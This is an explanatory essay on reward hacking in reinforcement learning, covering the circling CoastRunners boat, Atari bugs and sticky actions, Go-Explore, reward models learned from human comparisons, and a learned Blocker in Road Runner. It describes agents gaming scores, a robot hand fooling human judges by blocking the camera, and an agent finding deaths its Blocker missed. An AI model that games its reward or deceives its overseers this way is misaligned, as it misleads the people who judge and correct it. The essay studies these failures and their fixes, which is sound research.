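OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (December 2016), describes a boat that went in circles. OpenAI had included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems played racing games. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The team had assumed that a system with a high score would also be racing well.

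The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

Clark and Amodei did not report a patch, and in July 2026 their post still had no note of a later one. They proposed research that might prevent such cases by training agents on human demonstrations, using human feedback, or having agents learn from many similar games that a race is something to finish. They warned that the last approach could also go wrong, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never serious.

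OpenAI could not have stopped the boat from circling by adding a potential-based bonus to the game's score. Suppose a boat earns 100 points by finishing the course and 120 by circling in the lagoon. A potential that rises along the course would change both totals by the same amount, so circling would still be 20 points ahead. The 1999 theorem guarantees that such a bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged, whether or not that strategy is the one the designers wanted.

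OpenAI could have used the theorem by treating the finish as the real task and the points for targets as shaping rewards. Those points do not have the form the theorem requires. Each state has only one potential, so with γ = 1 the shaping rewards over any loop that returns to the same state must add up to zero. A lap of the lagoon returns the boat to where it started, with the same three targets in front of it, but the boat has gained points.

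A technical way around this is to include the score so far in the state and use it as the potential. But the potential has to be zero when the episode ends, so the boat would lose all its points at the finish, and the targets would no longer affect which policy was best.

The practical fix would have been to drop the points, reward the boat for finishing, and use its distance along the course as the potential. The designers would then have needed the boat's position, which they could not get from the score. A boat trained to race properly would also presumably have scored lower in the game than the boat in the lagoon, so anyone using the score as a benchmark would have preferred the wrong one.

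Simpler patches were also possible. If targets had stayed down once a boat hit them, the lagoon would soon have had no points left to collect, but this would have required changing the game itself. OpenAI could instead have rewarded the agent only once for each target, much as the city-navigation researchers did with their photographs. Either change would have made the training reward differ from the score that human players were trying to raise.

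OpenAI could also have left the training alone and recorded how often the boat finished. Whether the boat needed a patch depends on what the benchmark was for. CoastRunners worked as a test of how well an algorithm can raise a score, and the agent did very well, but as a test of racing it gave a high score to a boat that did not finish the race.

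## Atari games: one bug left in place, one loophole closed for everyone

OpenAI's boat-racing benchmark was internal, so the team could have changed the boat's reward without asking anyone, but a benchmark that many groups share is harder to change. In 2013 Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It runs the original games in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The agent usually sees the screen, chooses a joystick action, and receives a reward whenever the game awards points.

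In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) argue for testing programs on Atari games because the games differ a lot from one another, people find them challenging, and outsiders wrote them, so nobody can suspect a researcher of designing a test to suit a particular algorithm. A researcher who edits a game is less protected from that suspicion. Machado and colleagues also concede that a high score does not always mean progress, because an agent can get stuck collecting small rewards, as the boat did.

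### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies, and loses a life by jumping off the edge. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary search from the 1970s on eight Atari games, including Q*bert. In each generation, the computer made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to the 1.7 million numbers in each copy, and had each one play a game. It then blended the 50 best copies into the next network. Each game had three training runs, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours.

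One of the resulting agents gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

This trick worked only because Chrabaszcz and colleagues treated a whole game as one episode, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Other teams end a training episode when the agent loses a life, so the jump would have ended the episode before the agent could use the extra life. But Machado and colleagues advise against that rule because it relies on game-specific information and can make agents play worse.

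Another agent finished the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent's score rose quickly to nearly a million points before the episode reached its 25,000-step limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and say they do not know why it happens.

Their score table gives this agent's result as 263,242 ± 433,050, the mean and standard deviation of 30 test games. The agent did not always trigger the bug, and it scored low in 22 of the games. If the eight high-scoring games all had the same score and the 22 low-scoring games all had the same lower score, the published figures imply scores of about 970,000 to 980,000 in the high-scoring games and about 2,000 to 6,500 in the others. So probably no game ended near 263,242, and the mean was at least forty times the agent's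 usual score.

The other two training runs on Q*bert produced agents that averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. The agent that found the bug had by far the highest average of the three, but in a typical game the agent that averaged 16,673 would have easily outscored it.

The paper's main conclusion does not depend on that mean. To compare their algorithm with a more elaborate one from OpenAI, Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a statistical test that uses only the order of the scores, so a game worth a million points counts no more than any other win. Their algorithm did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7. A reader who looked only at the table could still badly misjudge how well it played Q*bert.

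Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not patch the game. They published the scores, their code and videos of both tricks, and their introduction lists the discovery of bugs in one game among the paper's contributions. A patch would have required a diagnosis, and without one it isn't certain that the fault was in the original game rather than the emulator. It is also unclear whether anyone has fixed it since.

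### An agent that played from memory

The Q*bert bug affected one game, but almost all of the games were deterministic. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator started each game in the same state every time, so an agent that pressed the same buttons at the same moments got exactly the same game. It could therefore earn a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without paying attention to the screen.

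Some of Machado's co-authors had built a program called the Brute to show how far a program could get by exploiting a game that never varies. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the results, as a branch of a tree. Because the same actions always produce the same results, one trial is enough to establish a sequence's score. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total, then plays it. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, and if that leads to a higher total, the new sequence replaces the old one as the best.

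In 2015 the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues later ran it again on five games for 50 million frames each. (The console shows 60 frames, or pictures, a second.) They compared it with two learning algorithms that respond to what is on the screen. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2015, uses a neural network to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. Sarsa, an older algorithm, makes similar estimates, in this case from hand-designed features of the screen.

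In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN and 4,173 for Sarsa. It also scored about twice as much as either in Space Invaders. In Beam Rider it managed only 1,132 points, against 4,687 for DQN and 2,098 for Sarsa, and in Freeway it barely scored. It still beat both learning algorithms in two of five games, even though it could not have coped with the slightest change, and the scores did not reveal this weakness.

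### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues wanted a patch that would defeat memorisation without making the games harder for agents that react to the screen. They also wanted to leave the emulator unchanged, and they thought changing the games themselves would be very hard. Their solution, sticky actions, changes only how the agent's chosen actions reach the game.

At each frame, the environment carries out the agent's chosen action with a probability of 75%. Otherwise it repeats the action it carried out in the previous frame. If an agent has been moving right and now chooses to jump, the probability is 75% that the jump starts immediately, 19% that it starts one frame late, and 5% that it starts two frames late. Longer delays make up the remaining 2% or so. If the agent keeps choosing the same action, a repeat makes no difference.

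The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the benchmark, says in its documentation (*Environment Specifications*) that 25% was the highest repeat probability at which human testers noticed no lag.

For a memorised sequence, however, these small delays add up. If a sequence switches actions twice a second, it makes ten switches in five seconds. Each switch happens on time with a probability of 0.75, so the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. The chance that every switch is on time falls to about 1 in 315 over ten seconds and about 1 in 1.8 million over 25 seconds. An agent that spent all 50 million frames on the same 25-second sequence could try it about 33,000 times, with a 2% chance of ever playing it exactly as planned.

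This estimate is a little too harsh, because some delays do no harm, such as when a character waiting by a wall waits one frame longer. But a late jump often leaves the character in a slightly different place, and from then on the memorised actions no longer fit. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the change in position.

Machado and colleagues then retested all three programs with sticky actions. They had adapted the Brute to track how often each action led to each result, so that it could at least run in a game with some randomness. The table shows average scores without and with sticky actions.

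| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with | Sarsa, without | Sarsa, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

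The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, and now came last in every game. DQN's scores hardly changed. Sarsa's fell by 10% to 20% in four of the five games, so the patch also hurt an agent that reacts to the screen, though much less than it hurt the Brute.

### Why the earlier patches were too weak

Researchers had known about the problem for some time and had tried other patches. The most common was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. This changes the starting position but leaves everything afterwards as predictable as before. An agent needs to memorise at most 31 openings, and in Freeway the delay has no effect.

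Chrabaszcz and colleagues used this kind of random start, and their Q*bert results show how little it can change the outcome. They list 12 results, each based on 30 test games. In nine of the 12, the standard deviation is zero, so all 30 games ended with the same score. That would be extremely unlikely with sticky actions.

Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would add plenty of variety, but a single wrong hop in Q*bert can send the character off the pyramid. Randomly delaying each action carries a similar risk, because the agent cannot cancel an action once the delay has begun. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick just before the character reaches the edge, and the previous action will probably stop in time.

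Machado and colleagues also mention a bug in Q*bert that an agent can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They heard about it from another researcher, Ziyu Wang, and don't describe it, so it's unclear whether it is the one Chrabaszcz and colleagues found. Sticky actions should make a bug like this harder to trigger on purpose, but they don't remove it, and an agent could still learn to exploit any bug that doesn't need such exact timing.

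### How widely people adopted the rule

Sticky actions soon became the default in some widely used software. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) described Google software for training agents on Atari games, with sticky actions on unless the user turned them off. Marc Bellemare helped write both this software and the proposal for sticky actions. None of Dopamine's four agents had used sticky actions in their first published results.

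The new default usually lowered scores. When Castro and colleagues changed only this setting, an agent called Rainbow still did better than DQN. When they switched from the originally published settings to their own defaults, which also changed when an episode ends, among other things, a different agent scored highest in Seaquest.

The benchmark now repeats actions with a probability of 25% by default, but many people use a ready-made version that does not. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the maintainers cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210 and kept two main versions of each game. The v5 version follows Machado's advice and has sticky actions. The foundation also kept v4, which has no sticky actions, because it was the most popular. It warns readers to check this setting before they compare training graphs.

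SLM Lab, another project that trains agents, also reports in its *Changelog* that most benchmarks still use the version without sticky actions, including those of three popular collections of training software. The mixture of rules was already causing trouble when Ali Taïga (2019) found that researchers were comparing agents trained with sticky actions to agents trained without them. The patch is available to everyone, but it closes the loophole only for those who choose to use it.

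According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, an October 2024 release added a tool for using sticky actions in environments other than Atari games.

### Did Go-Explore follow the rule?

A 2018 dispute over the game Montezuma's Revenge showed that researchers disagreed about the rule's purpose. In the game, the player explores underground rooms and may have to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. In November 2018 a team at Uber AI Labs announced that a new method, Go-Explore, had solved it. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported average scores of over 400,000. The previous best method had averaged 11,347.

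Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved copy of the game, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces a list of actions that leads to a high score. In the second phase, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using these lists as demonstrations. It first practises from a point near the end of a demonstration, then starts from earlier and earlier points as it improves.

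Critics objected that the first phase relied on the predictability that sticky actions were meant to remove. The team had tested its final networks only with the older kind of random start. In an update a week later, it said it had not known about the shift towards sticky actions. It tested the same networks with sticky actions, retrained them with sticky actions in the second phase, and published further results in January 2019. The table gives the average scores at each stage. The version with extra information tracked the character's position, the room, the level and the keys.

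| Montezuma's Revenge | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement, random starts only | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Networks retrained with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| Paper of January 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |

(The update gives 19,540 and 72,543 in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the version with extra information scored far higher in all the other tests.)

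The first networks had relied heavily on predictability. Sticky actions cut their average score by 45% without the extra information and by 85% with it. After retraining, the scores recovered, and by January they were higher than in the original announcement, so the final networks were clearly not just repeating memorised sequences.

The first phase still ran without sticky actions. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) argues that this should be allowed when the aim is a reliable agent. Engineers often train robots in a simulator, and they can make almost any simulator predictable. If the finished robot copes with an unpredictable world, how the search found the solution matters little. An agent that has to learn directly in the real world can't use this shortcut, so the team suggested separate benchmarks for the two situations.

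This is a reasonable argument, but Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions as a standard for training as well as testing. Most of the methods that Go-Explore beat had trained with randomness throughout, so they had solved a harder problem. The Go-Explore team acknowledged this and said that another method still held the record when training included randomness.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe how predictable training could go wrong. In their example, an agent has to cross a busy road and can either run between the cars or take a longer route over a bridge. If the cars always come at the same moments, the search will find a way to run across and will keep that route because it is shorter. No agent could do that reliably in real traffic, so the second phase would have only useless demonstrations to learn from.

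Sticky actions would not have blocked Go-Explore's most useful shortcut, which was reloading saved games. A program that can reload a saved game does not have to repeat the moves that led to it, so it does not matter much whether those moves would work a second time. The benchmark would need a separate rule about saved games to prevent this.

### The treasure room

Go-Explore found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of each level, the player spends a short time in a treasure room before moving to the next level. But after a particular sequence of actions, the player stays there indefinitely, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

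In the version without extra information, 57 of 100 searches finished the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring list of actions used the bug. To keep the bug from inflating their results, Ecoffet and colleagues removed these lists before the second phase. A player who triggers the bug can never reach the next level, so they could filter the lists without detecting the bug itself, by discarding every list that ended on a lower level than the highest one its search had reached.

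This patch changed the training data but not the game, so a network could still have rediscovered the bug while practising. This seems to have happened rarely or never on the first level, because the finished networks completed that level in 99.8% of tests, and a player stuck in the treasure room cannot complete it.

The version with extra information hardly needed a patch, and none of its best lists used the bug. Its search strongly favored situations on the highest level it had reached so far, which made it unlikely to return to earlier treasure rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues had chosen this preference to encourage exploration, but it also protected against the exploit.

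Ecoffet and colleagues explained how often their bug occurred and kept it out of their final Go-Explore scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described their Q*bert bug in the text but left its effect in the results table, so readers need to know about the bug to interpret those results.

### Why researchers leave the games alone

It can be hard to decide what counts as a bug in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents have also exploited a key that reappears, and people disagree about whether this is a bug or part of the design. In Pitfall, a character who dies always returns on the left side of the screen, so an agent that enters from the right can get past dangers in the middle by dying on purpose. Ecoffet and colleagues chose not to end episodes when the agent lost a life, partly so that it could use this trick.

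A group that patched such things would have to make dozens of decisions like these, and other groups would disagree with some of them. Every patch would also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, including those of human players. Repeating the old experiments would take a lot of computation, because agents usually train for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play, and the full benchmark has around 60 games. Machado and colleagues give this as one reason researchers compare results from different test conditions.

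These are good reasons not to edit individual games, but they don't justify publishing a misleading average. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could have left Q*bert unchanged and given the median score, or reported the games with the bug separately. Either would have shown readers what the agent usually did without affecting anyone else's results.

Sticky actions were worth the disruption because the memorisation loophole could distort results in almost any game, and one simple rule addressed it in all of them without requiring anyone to decide how a particular game should work. The main drawback was that new scores were not directly comparable with old ones. Clear version labels help with this, as long as people report which version they used.

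Some researchers replaced the game's score with a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. This led to a different kind of exploit, in which agents took advantage of the network's mistakes.

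## Rewards learned from human judgement, and the people who kept correcting them

Many tasks have no built-in score. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing one has to combine its rotation, its height and several other measurements. Six months after publishing its account of the circling boat, OpenAI reported in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that its researchers had spent two hours writing such a formula. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than when it learned from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to collect.

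### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment and learns from the rewards that the reward model predicts. In the second, the software sends a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the software adjusts the reward model to fit these answers, which changes the rewards the agent learns from.

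The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for the first clip add up to R₁ and those for the second to R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where e is about 2.718. Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance. If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts who will win.

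People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This changes the 73% to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05, or about 71%. During training, each answer adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second. The allowance matters most when one clip is obviously better. If the totals differ by 10, a wrong answer adds a penalty of at most 3, compared with 10 without the allowance.

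Contractors who did not know the algorithm supplied most of the human answers. The researchers told them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips, and to judge only what they could see in the clips. Most of the simulated robot tasks took 700 answers each, which was enough for the agents to come close to those trained on the real reward. Each Atari game took 5,500 answers, and the results varied more. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

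### A hand in front of the camera

In one experiment, an agent was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand. It instead learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips saw a flat picture, in which a hand near the camera can look much like a hand around the object.

The reward model could have predicted these judgements perfectly and still trained the wrong behaviour, because the judgements were mistaken. Collecting more judgements from the same pictures would have strengthened the exploit. OpenAI therefore added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

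OpenAI wrote that the change addressed "this particular problem" but did not report how often the hand grasped the object afterwards. Christiano and colleagues do not mention the episode in their technical paper.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

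*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explained that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches situations that nobody has judged. Some of the reward model's predictions there are too high, and the agent tends to find them because it is trained to seek high predicted reward. In Pong, an untrained agent probably misses the ball often and rarely scores, so feedback on early clips would show clearly that missing is bad but provide little information about winning. The reward model might then overrate long rallies, which contain no misses.

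Leike and colleagues attribute this exploit to stopping human feedback early. In the published comparison, however, the answers came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Even these consistent answers did not prevent the exploit when they all came from the beginning of training, so it did not depend on human mistakes.

The remedy was to spread the comparisons over the whole training run. For Atari games, the software collected 500 comparisons from the untrained agent, then collected more at a rate that fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. It trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new behaviour counted for more. With 3,300 answers from the program, the Pong agent matched or came close to an agent trained on the game's real score.

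### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the method by also giving the agent recordings of an expert playing. They used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per training run. A program that knew the game's score made most of the comparisons, so the team could run many experiments and check the reward model against that score.

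They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed during training while the agent's actual score collapsed.

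Ibarz and colleagues show these exploits in videos and trace them to rewards that come at slightly the wrong time. This can happen because the formula uses only the total reward for a clip of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, so a person's answer does not identify the moment that made one clip better. For example, a reward model might give points when a character walks up to a key, half a second before the character picks it up, and still predict most comparisons correctly. An agent could then collect points repeatedly by walking up to the key and stepping back, without ever taking it, much as the football robot kept touching the ball.

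During the original training, new comparisons kept correcting such errors. Near the end of a run, the schedule called for about five comparisons, or ten clips, for every 100,000 steps. An exploit that filled a tenth of the agent's time would appear in about one of those ten clips. If the other clip in the pair showed better play, the human evaluator's answer would count against the exploit, and the software would update the reward model before the next 100,000 steps.

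Continuing feedback therefore keeps patching the reward model. The person comparing clips only has to prefer the better one, without diagnosing the fault or even knowing that there is one. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the answers were wrong.

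This kind of patch works only after the agent has started misbehaving. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that preventing an exploit would require a reward model that is accurate in situations the agent has not visited. In a video game the delay does little harm, because the researchers can start again.

The process also doesn't necessarily produce a reward model that is safe to reuse. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the freezing test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 50 new agents for each setting. When they gave the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent produces clips of mostly good running, so the reward model learns too little about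 the clumsy movements a new agent makes while learning.

In a much simpler two-room world, they could prevent the failures by averaging five reward models, which reduced the falsely high rewards in places the original agent had seldom visited. They caution that this may not work on larger problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results with repaired reward functions, which could usually train new agents. In a blood-sugar control task, however, performance got worse when the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

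### When the judgements were the problem

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with human contractors in place of the program. In most games the agents did about as well as with the program's answers, but they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. The team had just one human-labelled run for each reward model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

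In Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the reward model learned from their judgements, the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball past, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for this, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, probably to encourage it, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

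More answers of the same kind would not have corrected these faults, just as more judgements from the same pictures would not have corrected the robot hand. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were also simple mistakes. These mistakes made little difference in most games but did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Another weakness of comparisons, even when every answer is right, is that they show which clip is better but not by how much. A choice between 10 points and 11 looks the same as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to come up for air, but the agents never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which the agent could make up for by using the extra time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also didn't show how much more it was worth to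 rescue divers and bring them to the surface.

Atari games show the score on the screen, where a reward model could have learned to read it, so both teams covered it with a black patch. But when Ibarz and colleagues accidentally placed the patch slightly differently in the expert recordings and in the agent's own games, the agent's score dropped to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

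### Blocking the action

The Seaquest agent could earn back its penalty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives this as a reason to block dangerous actions altogether, since an agent may accept a penalty to get a larger reward later. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had tested blocking on three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose an action that would lead to a forbidden outcome, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Like sticky actions, blocking changed how the agent's choices reached the game.

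Two of the researchers, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, watched for about four and a half hours. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate Saunders and Sastry's decisions. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

In Pong, the researchers forbade the agent to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, an arbitrary rule chosen because it was easy to learn. In Space Invaders, they forbade it to shoot its own defensive barriers. Without supervision, agents broke these rules more than 10,000 times in each game. Agents supervised first by a person and then by the Blocker never broke them, and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden area every time it tried to enter.

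Road Runner was a harder game, in which the player controls a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. The researchers forbade the agent to let the bird die on the first level, because earlier work had found that agents learned to die there on purpose. If the bird died at the right moment, it replayed part of the first level, where the agent could earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level.

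The first Blocker described in detail kept deaths low for most of the early training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die, which was to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The agent's bird looked different there than in the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't react. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

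Saunders and colleagues discovered the new exploit by watching videos. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. That still meant about 100 deaths per million frames.

The team also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could collect in an episode, so it could never gain by breaking the rule. The agents broke it much less often but never stopped completely. In Pong, the cause seemed to be forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it had few bad experiences left to learn from, and further training sometimes made the bad action likely again. A trained agent tried to break the rule about once in 83 episodes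 while it was still learning, and about once in 330 with learning switched off. When it also always took the action it rated most likely, it never tried. A correct reward can therefore fail to prevent an exploit, because further training can undo what the agent has learned.

### The price in human hours

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for how long someone has to watch. It multiplies the time needed per observation by the number of forbidden actions the Blocker needs as examples, and by the number of observations that go by for each such example. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one turned up every 166 observations:

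0.8 × 120 × 166 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Examples were quick to collect because the agent broke the rule so often. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden area, an example came up only about once in 100,000 observations. If examples had been that rare from the start, collecting 120 of them would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the team estimated that it would take at least a year.

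People who train physical robots still have the burden of watching them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems that let a person take control during training, the operator has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learned agent, with the human operator as a backup.

The papers on human feedback record this labour in far more detail than the earlier cases. Sims did not say how long it took to repair the simulator, and Krcah did not say how long it took to fix the two jumping scores. Christiano, Ibarz, Saunders and their colleagues had reason to count the judgements they used, because their methods were practical only if people could supply enough of them. The table gives the amount of human labour for one task or game.

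| Experiment | Who did the work | Human judgements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Mostly contractors | 700 comparisons | About 35 minutes to an hour |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Contractors | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Contractors | 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons | About 4.5 or 9 hours |
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | Two of the researchers | About 20,000 observations | 4 to 4.5 hours |
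| Saunders and colleagues, Road Runner repair | The researchers | Corrections to a set of 20,000 frames | 20 minutes |

(The times for the simulated robots and for Ibarz and colleagues follow from the papers' labelling speeds.)

Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of human work at about $36, based on the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. People also had to be available at the right times. In the human experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, so a full run took around ten days, although the labelling itself took only about nine hours. The expert recordings added between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game.

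The hours in the table are a minimum because they leave out most of the work of finding and diagnosing exploits. Saunders and colleagues timed their label corrections but not the search through videos that showed they were needed, and OpenAI gave no figure for the time spent noticing the misplaced robot hand or adding the white lines. The hours also don't show how many exploits the contractors corrected, since a contractor who preferred the better clip had no reason to record what was wrong with the other.

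## A simulator learned from data, and the agent that stopped its monsters from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict what would happen next in a level of the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. The agent found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing at it. Ha and Schmidhuber patched the exploit by making the predictions more random.

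### The game and its copy

The level, Take Cover, runs in VizDoom, a version of Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay still. The agent earns one point for each time step it survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and an agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

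Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes in which an agent acted at random. They made no other use of the real game until they tested their trained agents. From the recordings they built a system with three parts:

- V, for vision, compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. It has 4.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- M, for memory, predicts the next frame's 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and its own hidden state, a running summary of the episode so far. It also estimates the probability that the agent is about to die. It has 1.7 million parameters.
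- C, the controller, chooses the action. It multiplies each of its 1,088 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines whether the player moves left, moves right or stays still.

After training, M can replace the game. M predicts a frame, the controller, C, chooses an action, M predicts the next frame, and so on, without rendering images. Ha and Schmidhuber set C's weights by evolutionary search. In each generation, 64 controllers played 16 episodes each inside M's predictions, and a controller's fitness was its average survival time.

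### Monsters that never fired

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some episodes, kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The player's movement can't have either effect in the real game.

M was trained on random play, so its predictions were least reliable for patterns of movement that random play rarely produces. M could not even track the number of monsters in the room.

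Of the controller's 1,088 inputs, 1,024 came from the hidden state of the simulator, M. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory, which makes it much easier to find ways to manipulate the engine.

They don't report how long this controller survived in the real game, but the controllers they trained with very little randomness in the predictions died within about six seconds.

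### How temperature changes a prediction

M predicts the next frame as a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own probability, and the simulator draws the frame at random from this mixture. One curve might correspond to a monster that fires and another to a monster that waits.

A setting called temperature, written τ (tau), controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber took it from a program that draws sketches, which Ha and Eck (2017) describe in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*. It does two things. It multiplies the variance of each bell curve by τ, and it raises the probability of each curve to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two possibilities, an event of probability *p* gets the new probability

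p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

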